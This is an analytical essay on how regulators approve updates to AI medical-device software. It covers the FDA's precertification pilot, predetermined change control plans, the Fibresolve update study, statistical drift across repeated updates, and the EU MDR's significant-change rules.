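The FDA limited the pilot to nine firms because of the Paperwork Reduction Act. Under that law, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or firms.

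The FDA also limited any formal use of the new approach to De Novo requests, which are for devices with nothing similar on the market. It chose this route because it believed existing law allowed it. When the FDA grants a De Novo request for a moderate-risk device, it writes "special controls", the conditions that make this type of device safe enough to sell. The FDA planned to include parts of the appraisal, or requirements to collect data after sale, in these controls. In some cases the controls could then have allowed the firm to modify its product without a new review.

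The FDA had few devices to work with because few products qualified and it could draw on only nine firms. Thompson estimated that De Novo devices were about 1% of all medical devices, according to Epstein Becker Green, and predicted that software firms would take little interest.

The special controls caused another problem because they apply to a type of device, not to one company. Any firm that later wants to sell a similar product through the 510(k) route has to meet them. Suppose that the X-ray program had been the first of its kind and that its maker had joined the pilot. The FDA might have required monthly reports of missed collapsed lungs, because the maker already produced them. Every later rival using the 510(k) route would then have had to produce them too, even if it had not joined the pilot. The FDA found that it could not try the approach on a broad sample of devices or keep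 the resulting requirements from applying to firms outside the pilot.

This could have given the pilot firms an advantage unrelated to safety. The first firm through the pilot would have had its own practices written into the rules, and its competitors would have had to change their practices to comply. Nothing suggests that any of the nine joined for this reason, but a regulator that bases general requirements on one firm's practices should expect some firms to notice the advantage of going first.

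The FDA also couldn't require the nine firms to provide information beyond what the law already required. The firms volunteered a lot of information, but in different forms, and the agency struggled to combine it into a repeatable method.

For all these reasons, the pilot provides almost no evidence on whether faster updates make firms compete over safety. The FDA gave no firm precertified status during the tests. Pear Therapeutics, one of the nine firms in the pilot, announced that its insomnia treatment Somryst would be the first product submitted through the new pathway, as MobiHealthNews reported, so taking part may have had some value as publicity. But it saved no firm any time, so the months saved per update in the investment formula were zero, and a firm that responds only to that reward would have spent nothing extra to qualify. Because the pilot never offered faster updates, its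 results aren't evidence against the hope that firms will invest in safety to get them.

### The objections

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the FDA in October 2018 with doubts about the program. The agency answered in June 2019 that precertification was critical to smart oversight of a fast-changing field. The senators wrote again that autumn with 18 detailed questions, as MedTech Dive reported. They doubted that appraisals could ensure public safety and that data collected after sale would work as a safeguard. They also asked whether Congress had meant the De Novo route for pilots that fundamentally changed how the FDA reviews devices.

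The FDA maintained that it had the authority to run the pilot but accepted that a full program would need new legislation. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, had already told the agency that the program might never deliver what it promised without an act of Congress. In its 2022 report, the FDA largely confirmed this, concluding that its approach was not practical under existing law. It asked for a new framework but didn't say which powers it wanted. Thompson told Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, that the agency had wasted years on a program it should have known it couldn't carry out. He also blamed the industry for encouraging it. He preferred approving a plan for a product's future changes, which the FDA was already doing for some products.

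The objections about measurement are harder to answer with a new law. The senators asked why firms with little or no experience of medical devices should be able to qualify. The 2019 plan addressed this by having such firms enter at Level 1 and letting them skip review only for certain lower-risk products. Thompson thought the agency dodged the question in its June reply and mostly described how open-minded it was.

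Thompson worried about the opposite mistake, and argued in *Applying data science principles to FDA's PreCert Program* that appraisals were subjective and biased towards established companies. A start-up can't show years of complaint records, however careful it is. Thompson usually represents established companies, so on this point he was arguing against his clients' interests.

The senators feared that the appraisal would admit undeserving firms, and Thompson feared that it would shut out some good ones. An appraisal that measures safety badly could do both. To answer either concern, the FDA needed evidence that firms with better appraisals later had fewer dangerous failures, and it had none.

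The senators also asked why firms' indicators would be confidential. The FDA planned to receive summary reports from each firm, perhaps every quarter, and to keep them private as far as freedom-of-information law allowed. Thompson suspected in 2022 that the agency actually wanted to make such data public, to embarrass firms into behaving better. Some embarrassment might have helped competition over safety. A hospital choosing between two precertified X-ray programs would have known that both makers had passed, and could have read a description of each product on the FDA's website, but it couldn't have compared the makers' records. A firm with half as many failures as its rival would have had no official way to prove it.

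### Two schemes that did operate

Regulators already assess how carmakers manage software updates. UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate for its software update management system. In the EU, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022. To get the certificate, the manufacturer must show that it can identify which software each vehicle runs, work out which other systems an update will affect, test and document the update, and protect it from tampering. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the earlier version or go into a safe state. The certificate lasts for up to three years, and the authority that issued it can withdraw it sooner.

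The vehicle still needs its own approval. For each update, the manufacturer has to work out whether it affects anything the authorities approved, such as the brakes or the steering. If the update changes what they approved, the manufacturer has to go back to them before releasing it. Regulation 156 therefore relies much less on appraising the firm than the FDA's 2019 plan did. The appraisal establishes that a firm can keep track of its software and install it safely, while a separate examination of the brakes establishes whether they work. The FDA arrived at a similar division of labour in 2022.

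We can't learn much about competition over safety from the certification rule, though. Every manufacturer needs the certificate to sell new models in the markets that apply the rule, so holding one gives nobody an advantage. We also have no group of similar uncertified firms whose failures we could compare with those of certified firms.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rewarded selected firms through its National Environmental Performance Track, which ran from 2000 to 2009. Factories and other facilities could join if they had a good record of obeying environmental law, had an independently assessed system for managing their environmental effects, and committed to doing better than the law required. In return they got public recognition, fewer routine inspections, and some flexibility in the rules, such as permission to keep hazardous waste on site for 180 days instead of 90.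 More than 500 facilities were members by the end.

The EPA's inspector general examined the Performance Track program in 2007 and found that only 2 of 30 sampled members had met all of their commitments, although most had made progress. Most had better records on compliance and toxic releases than their industry's average, but some did not. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) compared members with similar facilities that hadn't joined. It found that members differed mainly in being more eager to work with government and community groups, and it found little evidence that they were the top environmental performers the EPA said they were.

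Performance Track seems to have selected for firms that valued membership itself, partly because its rewards were small. Even a very clean factory won't apply for a plaque and permission to store waste longer if it dislikes meeting with regulators. A reward of months of extra sales would attract a much wider range of firms, including some that care about safety only because admission requires it. The regulator would then have to rely more on its appraisal to tell firms apart, and the FDA's appraisal relied heavily on conversation. A firm with articulate managers and a well-rehearsed presentation would probably have done well in it.

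### What a usable appraisal would need

The FDA concluded that it would have to define in advance what an appraisal measures, and train dedicated teams so that different teams would reach the same result. It should also set the pass mark in advance and use the same definitions for every firm. If firms decide what counts as a critical defect, the regulator will end up rewarding lenient definitions. Examiners should be able to recalculate a sample of the figures from the firm's logs, including logs of failures the firm considered too minor to report. The regulator should also decide who belongs to the unit being appraised, or at least make sure that it includes everyone who can change the product.

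The regulator then has to check whether the score predicts failures. If each of the nine firms released four updates a year and 2% of updates introduced a dangerous failure, as in the earlier example, they would together have about two such failures in three years, too few to show whether the appraisal worked. With 200 firms, the regulator could compare the half with better scores to the other half. If the better-scoring half introduced a failure in 1% of their updates and the rest in 3%, the regulator could expect about 4 failures a year in the first group and 12 in the second, and would have a fairly clear answer within two or three years.

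The regulator could test its appraisal before giving any firm privileges, by appraising firms while all their products still go through ordinary review. The results would show whether the appraisal identifies safer firms when none has a reason to train for it. The regulator would need to check the scores again once they became worth money, because some firms would learn to score higher without improving in any other way. Counting close calls that did no harm would give the regulator more data, but only if it could find them without relying on firms to report them voluntarily.

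New firms need a way to qualify that doesn't depend on a long record. They could start with low-risk products, as the FDA proposed, or accept closer checks of each release until they have built a record that someone outside the firm has verified. This slows them down at the start, which is unfair to the careful ones, but a regulator that relies on their written procedures can hardly tell which firms are careful.

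## Writing and testing a plan for future changes

The FDA calls a change plan a predetermined change control plan, or PCCP. To approve one, it has to decide only whether a particular kind of change, tested in a particular way, would leave one device safe, not whether the firm is careful. The agency proposed such plans for AI devices in 2019, while the precertification pilot was still running, and Congress authorised them in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA described the new provision, section 515C of the device law, as "self-executing", so firms could submit plans at once. The agency issued its guidance for AI devices two years later, and the current version dates from August 2025.

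### What goes into a plan

The U.S. Code lets the FDA accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes. A firm therefore can't get a weak product onto the market by promising to improve it later. A 510(k) device must also stay substantially equivalent to the older device it resembles. The agency may insist on performance requirements for each change, labelling that keeps up with the changes, and notification if a changed device doesn't work as intended.

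The first part of the plan is the description of modifications, in which the FDA recommends listing only a "limited number" of changes (FDA Law Blog, *Small Change*, 2025). *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual types. A firm may retrain the program on new data to improve its accuracy, let it accept new inputs or work with other equipment, or change something about its use, such as how it performs in a defined group of patients. The firm also states whether each update will be installed automatically or manually, and whether every hospital will get the same version. If each hospital's copy adapts to local patients, the copies could all end up different, and the firm needs a way to test them all.

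The next part, the modification protocol, sets out how the firm will collect and label new data, retrain the program, test the result, install the update and tell users about it. For the portable-scanner update, the X-ray firm's protocol might require that the test images come from hospitals that supplied no training data, that two radiologists agree on the diagnosis for each image, and that the program detect at least 90% of collapsed lungs.

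The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and the combined effect of all of them. Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to stand. Retraining the program on images from these scanners might make it better for those patients but slightly worse for everyone else, so the firm would have to explain how it would detect and prevent the decline.

Planned changes must stay within the device's intended use, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, so the X-ray firm couldn't use its plan to start detecting broken ribs. The firm must also make each change in the way the plan describes. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* lists this separately from the requirement that the plan include the change.

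If the retrained X-ray program detected only 88% of collapsed lungs, the firm couldn't release it under the plan, even though the plan lists retraining. The firm could submit the new version for ordinary review, abandon it, or retrain and test again. Unless the protocol limits the number of attempts, the firm can keep retraining and testing until a version passes, and the more versions it tries, the more likely one is to pass by luck.

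The firm itself decides whether an update has passed, so a lenient protocol can let a worse version reach hospitals without the firm breaking any rule.

### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve is a program that reads CT scans of the lungs to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease that is hard to tell apart from about 200 others. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a plan for future changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update that followed. Most of the researchers work for IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve.

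Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out after a full breath), and combines the two models' outputs. If any of this information is missing, the program falls back on version 1. This example shows that a plan can cover larger changes than retraining on more data.

The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets, which were to identify more than 30% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly rule out the disease in more than 80% of patients without it (specificity). Version 2 also could not perform more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, a limit called the non-inferiority margin.

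The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Version 1 identified 34 of those 83 and version 2 identified 37, a gain of 3.6 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. Among the 217 patients without the disease, version 1 correctly classified 188 and version 2 correctly classified 191, a gain of 1.4 percentage points with an interval from −0.5 to +3.7.

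A non-inferiority test depends on the lower end of the interval. The lower ends are −1.2 and −0.5, both far above −10, so version 2 passed easily. The test doesn't show that version 2 is better, because both intervals include zero. The versions disagreed about only 10 of the 300 patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them, which is encouraging but could be luck. On the high-quality scans the company intends the program for, version 2 found 23 of 40 cases and version 1 found 22.

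Ten points is a generous margin. A version that identified three fewer patients than version 1, instead of three more, would probably have passed too. It would have lost 3.6 points, and with an interval as wide as the real one, the lower end would have been about −9.

The company based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. Version 1's sensitivity was 41% in these patients, with an interval that started at 31%. Under this method, a smaller original study gives a wider interval, and so a looser margin for every later update. A firm that tested its first version thoroughly would therefore face a stricter test than a firm that didn't. The FDA could avoid this problem by basing the margin on how many extra missed cases doctors would tolerate.

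Testing both versions on the same patients keeps differences between patients from distorting the comparison, so a fairly small group gives a fairly precise answer. But these patients came from the study that supported Fibresolve's authorisation, and the company already knew how version 1 had done on them. None of them was in the training data, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe making a single planned modification. Another firm with the same kind of plan, though, could try ten modifications on the same patients and release the one with the best score.

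The patients also came from only two American centres, and their records date from 2005 to 2018, so their results can't show how the update performs on new scanners or on a different mix of patients. For 29 of the 300, the breathing measurement was missing, so both versions gave the same answer by design.

Version 2 also kept a known weakness, since both versions identified only 11.8% of patients who had the disease but whose lungs still worked well. An update can pass a non-inferiority test despite such a weakness, because the test only requires the new version to be no worse than the old one. Updates to the X-ray program could likewise keep passing while the program still missed collapsed lungs in patients with chest tubes, unless its plan set a separate target for those patients.

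Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that such improvements could previously take years to reach patients. Review alone doesn't usually take that long. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a median review time of 151 days for AI devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024. Most of the time presumably goes into running new clinical studies, which the company avoided by returning to patients it already had. If so, the company saved more time by relying on weaker evidence than by not needing a review.

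### How small losses add up

Version 2 of Fibresolve had only one earlier version to outperform. By version 6, it matters a great deal whether a protocol compares the update with version 5 or version 1.

Suppose an original program detects 90% of cases, the margin is 10 points, and each of five updates loses 3 points. Sensitivity falls to 87%, then 84%, 81%, 78% and 75%. If the firm compares each update with the version just before it, all five pass because 3 is less than 10, yet together they lose 15 points. Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep, a form of cumulative drift. If the firm instead compares each update with the original, the first three pass at −3, −6 and −9, and the fourth fails at −12. This limits the drift but still lets the program lose 9 points.

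In practice the limit would be tighter, because the firm has to estimate these losses from a sample. With an interval of about 5 points on either side, as in the Fibresolve study, the second update would already fail when compared with the original, since its interval would reach down to −11. If each update were compared with the previous version instead, its interval would reach only −8, so all five would still pass.

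The U.S. Code prevents drift from spreading to other firms' products. A rival that wants 510(k) clearance for a similar device can compare it only with the version the FDA reviewed, not with later versions changed under a plan. The same rule keeps improvements made under a plan from raising the standard for other firms. If a firm used its plan to halve the number of cases its device missed, rivals would still only have to match the old version.

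Repeated testing also raises the chance that an unacceptable version will pass, even if every version is compared with the original. The Fibresolve analysis used a test with a 5% error rate, so a version just bad enough to be unacceptable would pass one time in twenty. If a firm tests twenty such versions, each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To bring that chance back to about 5%, the firm would have to cut the error rate of each test to 0.25%. It would then need more than twice as many patients per test to keep an 80% chance of passing a good update.

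### Rules for approving a long series of updates

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated what happens when a firm keeps proposing new versions of a program that sorts patients into ill and healthy, and a fixed rule approves or rejects each version. An update is acceptable if it improves sensitivity or specificity and worsens neither by more than 5 points.

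They tried six rules. Of the two simplest, one rejects every update and the other approves every update. A third compares each proposal with the original version, and a fourth compares it with the most recently approved version. The remaining two compare each proposal with every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals over 15 rounds of proposals.

This limit works like a budget. Each test uses up some of the permitted error, and the firm gets that amount back once the test is more than 15 rounds old. With a fixed budget, tests must be strict when the firm proposes many versions, because each test can use only a little. The more flexible rule adds to the budget whenever the firm proves that a new version is better than the last proven improvement, so later updates face an easier test.

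Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. In the first scenario below, the firm proposes versions that slowly get worse. In the next, its proposals improve for 15 rounds and then alternate between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In the last, every proposal is 4 points better than the version in use.

| Approval rule | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Large gains: average sensitivity |
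|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve every update | no better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with all, fixed budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Compare with all, budget grows with proven gains | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

The drift in the arithmetic example was possible because each update was compared with the latest version. In the slow-decline scenario, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the firm alternated which measure got worse. Each update looked like a fair trade, but after about nine approved updates both measures had fallen by around 7 points.

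Comparing each update with the original stopped that decline but worked badly when the quality of proposed updates rose and fell. The original was weak in that scenario, so almost any update beat it, and the rule approved more than 40, including many that lost earlier gains. The Fibresolve plan also compares new versions with the original, so it would not detect the problem if version 3 were worse than version 2 but still better than version 1. A plan could require comparison with both the original and the best version so far.

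The budget rules avoided both kinds of loss, but they approved good updates more slowly. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the period was almost 4 points lower under the fixed budget than under a rule that approved everything. Patients would have gone without those improvements while the firm gathered enough data to prove them.

The growing budget is relevant to competition over safety because firms get faster approval by proving improvement. Under an ordinary change plan, a firm gains nothing by beating its targets. In the simulation, though, the growing budget raised average sensitivity only slightly, by less than half a point compared with the fixed budget, even with large gains in every round.

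Feng and colleagues also point out that firms may want updates that help nobody. Drug companies have used small modifications to extend patents and to sell a product as new and improved. A product that keeps changing is also harder for competitors to compare with their own. Advance approval makes such updates easier, so the requirement that an update improve at least one measure is useful, though a firm could meet it with a very small improvement.

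None of these rules can limit errors forever without blocking too many good updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review a product thoroughly every couple of years, while an automatic rule approves updates in between. For the X-ray program, the FDA might let the plan expire after two years unless the firm showed how the current version compared with the original and with the best version since.

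### When the patients change

In the main simulations, the patients stay the same. Feng and colleagues also ran one in which the best version at one moment could be the worst a little later. Under the fixed-budget rule, sensitivity ended at 63%, compared with 77% if the firm had never updated. The rule had approved versions that did well on recent data just before conditions changed.

Never updating a program also has risks. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, tested approval rules on a program that predicted which intensive-care patients would die in the hospital, using ten years of records from a Boston hospital. Without updates, the program's error score rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every quarterly update brought the average down to 0.075. A similar test used a program that predicted the star ratings of Yelp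 reviews from their text. Without updates, its average error grew from 0.85 stars to 1.15.

A regulator can't know in advance how fast conditions will change, or whether a firm's updates will be any good. Feng proposes running several approval rules side by side, from very cautious to very permissive, and giving more weight to those that have recently led to fewer errors. The program can also abstain, making no prediction and leaving the case to a doctor. Abstaining carries a fixed penalty, but it is the best choice when every version of the program is doing badly. As long as conditions don't change too abruptly, the average error can't exceed the penalty for abstaining plus a small margin.

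A version of this method with twelve rules was the only approach that did at least as well as the best single rule in all four simulated settings. On the hospital records, its average error was about 0.08, slightly worse than approving everything, but it limited how bad the results could get. On the Yelp reviews, it did almost as well as repeated statistical testing, the best single rule there.

The method needs a fresh sample of patients in every round, with the correct diagnosis for each. The X-ray firm could get the diagnoses quickly, because a radiologist reads every image soon after the program does. For Fibresolve, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. If IMVARIA released a bad update in January, it would have to wait until August for the final diagnoses of half of that month's patients. A firm that waits this long should release updates less often,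 or release each one to a few hospitals first.

### How many devices have plans

Few firms have used the new law. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covered 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

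Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, which is a much higher figure. The difference in years doesn't explain the gap. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. At most 12 could therefore have been cleared in 2024, but Almarie and colleagues counted 15 radiology devices with plans that year.

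The researchers must therefore have classified some devices differently, probably because they used different records. Almarie and colleagues read the FDA's published summaries by hand and counted the devices whose summaries included a plan, while Dabek and colleagues used FDA databases. In the radiology review, the public database and the summaries did not match for 9 of the 34 devices, and the reviewers had to settle each case themselves. Carvalho and colleagues found only 15 AI devices with plans by the end of 2024, so the lower figure seems closer to what most researchers would count. By either count, more than four in five devices had no plan.

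Both percentages may understate the share of products that have a plan. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that each entry on the FDA's list is an authorisation, and that successive versions of the same product can appear as separate entries. A firm that gets three updates cleared without a plan adds three more entries, while a firm that makes the same updates under a plan adds none.

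Dabek and colleagues also checked whether the public could see four elements of each plan: the list of modifications, the protocol, the impact assessment and the arrangements for notifying users. All four were public for 72% of the devices with plans. Of those that described how the firm would notify users, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and 33% on a notice in the program. A radiologist who doesn't reread the instructions might not learn that the program has changed.

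The information buyers most need to compare firms is harder to find. The radiology review found no public summary that described continuous performance monitoring or what decline would lead the firm to retrain its program. Hospitals therefore can't tell which maker would notice a problem sooner, much as they couldn't have compared precertified firms.

### Why so few, and who benefits

Part of the reason is that the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices only in December 2024, when many of the devices in these studies were already on sale or under review. A firm with an older 510(k) device also has to make a new submission to get a plan. The 22 radiology devices cleared with plans in 2025 suggest that use is growing.

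A plan may also save less time than it seems to, because it helps only with significant changes that the firm foresaw. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses an EU proposal to adopt similar plans, notes that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes. Suppose the X-ray firm's plan covers only one of its four significant updates a year. If the plan saves 2.5 months, and each month is worth $0.6 million, the firm gains $1.5 million a year, compared with $6 million if it could skip every review. That would pay for a decent test set and the staff to maintain it, but not for the $5 million of safety infrastructure in the earlier example.

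Dabek and colleagues call the low use a "missed opportunity" and suspect barriers that nobody has identified yet. Most firms may instead have worked out the benefit and found it small. If the benefit is too small to persuade firms to write a plan, it is unlikely to persuade them to rebuild how they test and monitor their products. Researchers could test this explanation by asking firms that considered a plan why they decided against it.

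Dabek and colleagues found that the authorisation process was generally accessible to firms with different levels of experience, although experienced firms ought to have an advantage. They know which changes their customers usually ask for, they have data from earlier versions, and they may have a group of test patients ready, as IMVARIA did. But a firm that can get a plan authorised won't necessarily profit from it. For the small rival, whose updates are worth only $0.1 million a month, the same one-update plan would bring in $250,000 a year. If writing and maintaining a plan costs $500,000, the X-ray firm makes money on it and the small rival doesn't, however careful the rival is.

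In Almarie and colleagues' data, plans were also more common for devices from American firms (17 of 71, or 24%) than for those from foreign firms (11 of 97, or 11%). Familiarity with the FDA may partly explain the difference. The agency will discuss a draft plan with a firm beforehand, and the law firm Foley & Lardner strongly recommends doing so in *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, although the FDA doesn't authorise anything at that stage.

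Some firms want their experience to count for much more. In October 2025 the radiology software company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt certain AI programs from 510(k) review. As the company explains in *Closing the AI innovation gap*, a firm that already held a clearance could have qualified by accepting extra conditions, such as monitoring its products after sale and training users. This was close to precertification, except that an earlier clearance would have replaced the appraisal.

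In April 2026, the FDA denied a request for a 510(k) exemption for radiology AI devices. It cited the risk of false results, differences in performance between devices and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. In a passage quoted by Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency also wrote that a firm holding a clearance may not be proficient in the processes used to develop the device, or even have experience with them. A firm can buy a cleared product or hire someone else to build it. The FDA suggested that firms use change plans instead.

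A firm's record doesn't currently count for much in change plans either. FDA Law Blog raised the question of whether the agency would reject a plan from a firm that inspectors had caught breaking the rules for controlling design changes. Rejecting such plans would give firms a reason to follow those rules before they applied, and the FDA could use inspection reports it already has.

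## Deciding which changes need a new review: the EU's medical device transition

When a firm has no change plan, or its plan doesn't cover an update, someone has to decide whether the update is big enough to need a new review. In the European Union, that decision has also determined which law applies to older medical devices since May 2021. Makers may keep selling these devices under the previous, easier law as long as they make no significant changes to them. A maker that does make a significant change has to meet the new standard before it can sell the changed version.

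### The new law

In 2021, Regulation 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), replaced two directives from the early 1990s that had covered most medical devices in the EU. The MDR requires stronger clinical evidence and closer monitoring after sale, and it moves a lot of software into higher risk classes.

The classes, from lowest risk to highest, are I, IIa, IIb and III. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro* explains that requirements get stricter as the risk rises. Above class I, the maker has to involve a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products.

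Rule 11 of the MDR puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default, in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration (Khan and Saeed, 2026, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*). Under the directives, much of this software was in class I, and its makers simply declared that it met the rules. The X-ray program was probably in class I too. Since a missed collapsed lung can kill, a notified body might now put the program in class III, though its maker could argue for a lower class because a radiologist still reads every image.

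Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, so some makers may try to avoid the device rules altogether by adding a disclaimer that their program is merely advisory. Khan and Saeed would also consider how far the software foreseeably shapes decisions about individual patients. Under that approach, a tool that reorders a radiologist's worklist could count as a device regardless of its disclaimer.

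A notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines the technical file, or a sample of files if the maker sells many medium-risk devices. It then issues a certificate and returns for regular audits. If the maker plans a substantial change to its quality system or range of devices, it has to tell the notified body and wait for its assessment. So the EU already appraises firms, as the FDA's precertification would have done, but it also examines products. A maker that passes can sell its devices, but doing well in the appraisal doesn't let it update them faster than a rival that barely passed.

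### Staying under the old law

Article 120 of the MDR lets older products, called legacy devices, stay on sale for a limited time. The deadline was originally May 2024 but is now 31 December 2027 for class III devices and most class IIb implants, and 31 December 2028 for most others. The X-ray program would have until the end of 2028. If it was in class I, it could stay on sale for more than seven years after the new law took effect without certification from a notified body.

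A legacy device loses this protection if its maker significantly changes its design or intended purpose. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023) explains how to decide whether a change counts. The group represents the EU's member states, and its guidance isn't legally binding. The maker first asks whether a change concerns the design or intended purpose, and then whether it is significant. The maker keeps a written justification for the authorities and should ask its notified body if in doubt. The notified body checks changes during its audits or beforehand.

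Changes to the firm generally don't require a new review. A maker can merge with another company, open a new factory or switch suppliers without affecting the device's status, provided that the certified legal entity survives and the specifications stay the same. Unlike the FDA's precertification plan, the EU rule is based on the product, so a device can keep its old certificate after the people who made it safe have left the firm.

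During the EU's transition, a significant change creates much more work for a maker than it does in the United States. An American firm submits the changed device for review under the same standards as before. In the EU, notified bodies can no longer issue certificates under the old directives, so the maker needs an MDR certificate for the whole product, including the parts it didn't change.

### A patch, a retrained model and a new group of patients

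A security patch for the X-ray program normally wouldn't require full certification. The Medical Device Coordination Group lists security updates as non-significant as long as they don't worsen the balance of risks and benefits. The same goes for routine updates to a standard operating system. But moving from Windows 10 to Windows 11 is significant if the maker has to modify its own software for the move. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, so a maker in this position has to choose between keeping an ageing operating system and going through full certification.

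Retraining the program on new images would probably be a significant change. Under the guidance's flowchart for software, any update that changes an algorithm is significant. Under the accompanying text, which is less strict, an algorithm change is significant if it affects how the device works or is controlled and may alter the diagnosis or treatment. Retraining is meant to change which images the program flags, so the X-ray update is likely significant under the text too. The maker could try to argue that retraining only restores accuracy the program has lost, since the guidance allows bug fixes that return a device to its original specification. The maker could also make the program faster, because improvements that reduce delay aren't significant, but it is much harder to make the program more accurate without making a significant change.

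If the maker had sold the program only for adults, extending it to children would be a significant change, because the guidance lists any additional target population as one. Narrowing the population is not significant, so once the maker discovers the chest-tube fault, it can tell hospitals to stop using the program on patients with chest tubes and keep the program's legacy status. This protects those patients from false reassurance. But if the maker retrains the program to work for them, it changes the algorithm and probably needs an MDR certificate.

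The EU guidance exempts corrective actions, which remove the cause of an actual or potential breach of the rules or of some other undesirable situation. If the national authority where the maker is based assesses and accepts the action, the change counts as non-significant even if it alters the design or intended purpose. The chest-tube fix seems to qualify. Under this guidance, unlike the FDA's rules, the reason for a change can count in its favour.

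The exemption protects the device's legal status, but the authority still has to assess the fix. If the device has a certificate from a notified body, the maker also has to submit the change to that body under their usual arrangements, and this second review could delay an urgent repair.

Makers might be tempted to present ordinary improvements as corrections, since "undesirable situation" is a broad term. But to do so, a maker has to tell the authority that the product it now sells has a problem, and it may then have to warn its customers. This discourages makers from using the tactic for a small gain in accuracy.

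### Why a maker might leave a product alone

Suppose two firms sell similar X-ray programs, both legacy devices. One firm improves its program by retraining it. To sell the new version, it has to produce the stronger clinical evidence the MDR requires, pay a notified body to review it, and wait for the result. The other firm leaves its program unchanged and can keep selling it on the old evidence until the end of 2028. The rule therefore applies the higher standard first to the firm that improved its product.

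The firm improving its program can keep selling the old version while the notified body examines the new one. But it has a reason to stop developing the program, since every further change could complicate the assessment. If certification takes 18 months and the firm normally releases four significant updates a year, six will be waiting by the end. Until then, customers go without them, including any that would make the program safer but don't qualify as corrections.

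There is still a good argument for the rule. Without it, a maker could have replaced nearly everything in an old product, kept selling it under the old certificate, and avoided the MDR until the deadline. But the rule applies equally to changes that improve an algorithm and changes that make it worse. A narrower rule could have required MDR evidence only for the changed part and left the rest of the product until the deadline.

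The EU applied the MDR's rules on monitoring and incident reporting to legacy devices straight away. A maker therefore has to monitor for faults to the new standard even when its device was approved on the old evidence, and the corrective-action exemption helps it fix the faults it finds. This works fairly well for faults that clearly endanger patients, but it does less for the gradual improvements that a firm competing on safety would want to release.

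### The queue for certificates

The transition would have mattered less if makers could have got MDR certificates quickly, but certification fell far behind. In January 2023, when it proposed extending the deadlines, the European Commission reported that by October 2022 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. At that rate, notified bodies expected to have issued around 7,000 by May 2024. More than 21,000 certificates under the old directives were due to expire by then, most of them in the last five months.

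The gap was too large to close in the 16 months left. Two-thirds of devices would not necessarily have disappeared, because one certificate can cover many devices and some makers were going to drop or combine products anyway.

Figures on waiting times and withdrawn products come mostly from the industry. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the device makers' lobby group, firms put the average time to certification at 13 to 18 months, and more than half said they planned to cut their product ranges. These answers are less reliable than the official counts because the firms with the worst experiences had the most reason to respond, all of them stood to gain from a longer deadline, and some may not drop the products they planned to drop. The survey also didn't assess the quality of the products. A firm that can't produce evidence for an old device may be withdrawing it because complying with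 the law costs too much or because the evidence doesn't exist.

The EU postponed the start of the MDR by a year, to 2021, because of the pandemic, and in March 2023 it moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes the repeated extensions of the transition periods to bottlenecks at the notified bodies. Crowell & Moring describe the extensions as a short-term way to reduce the risk of shortages without fixing the underlying problems.

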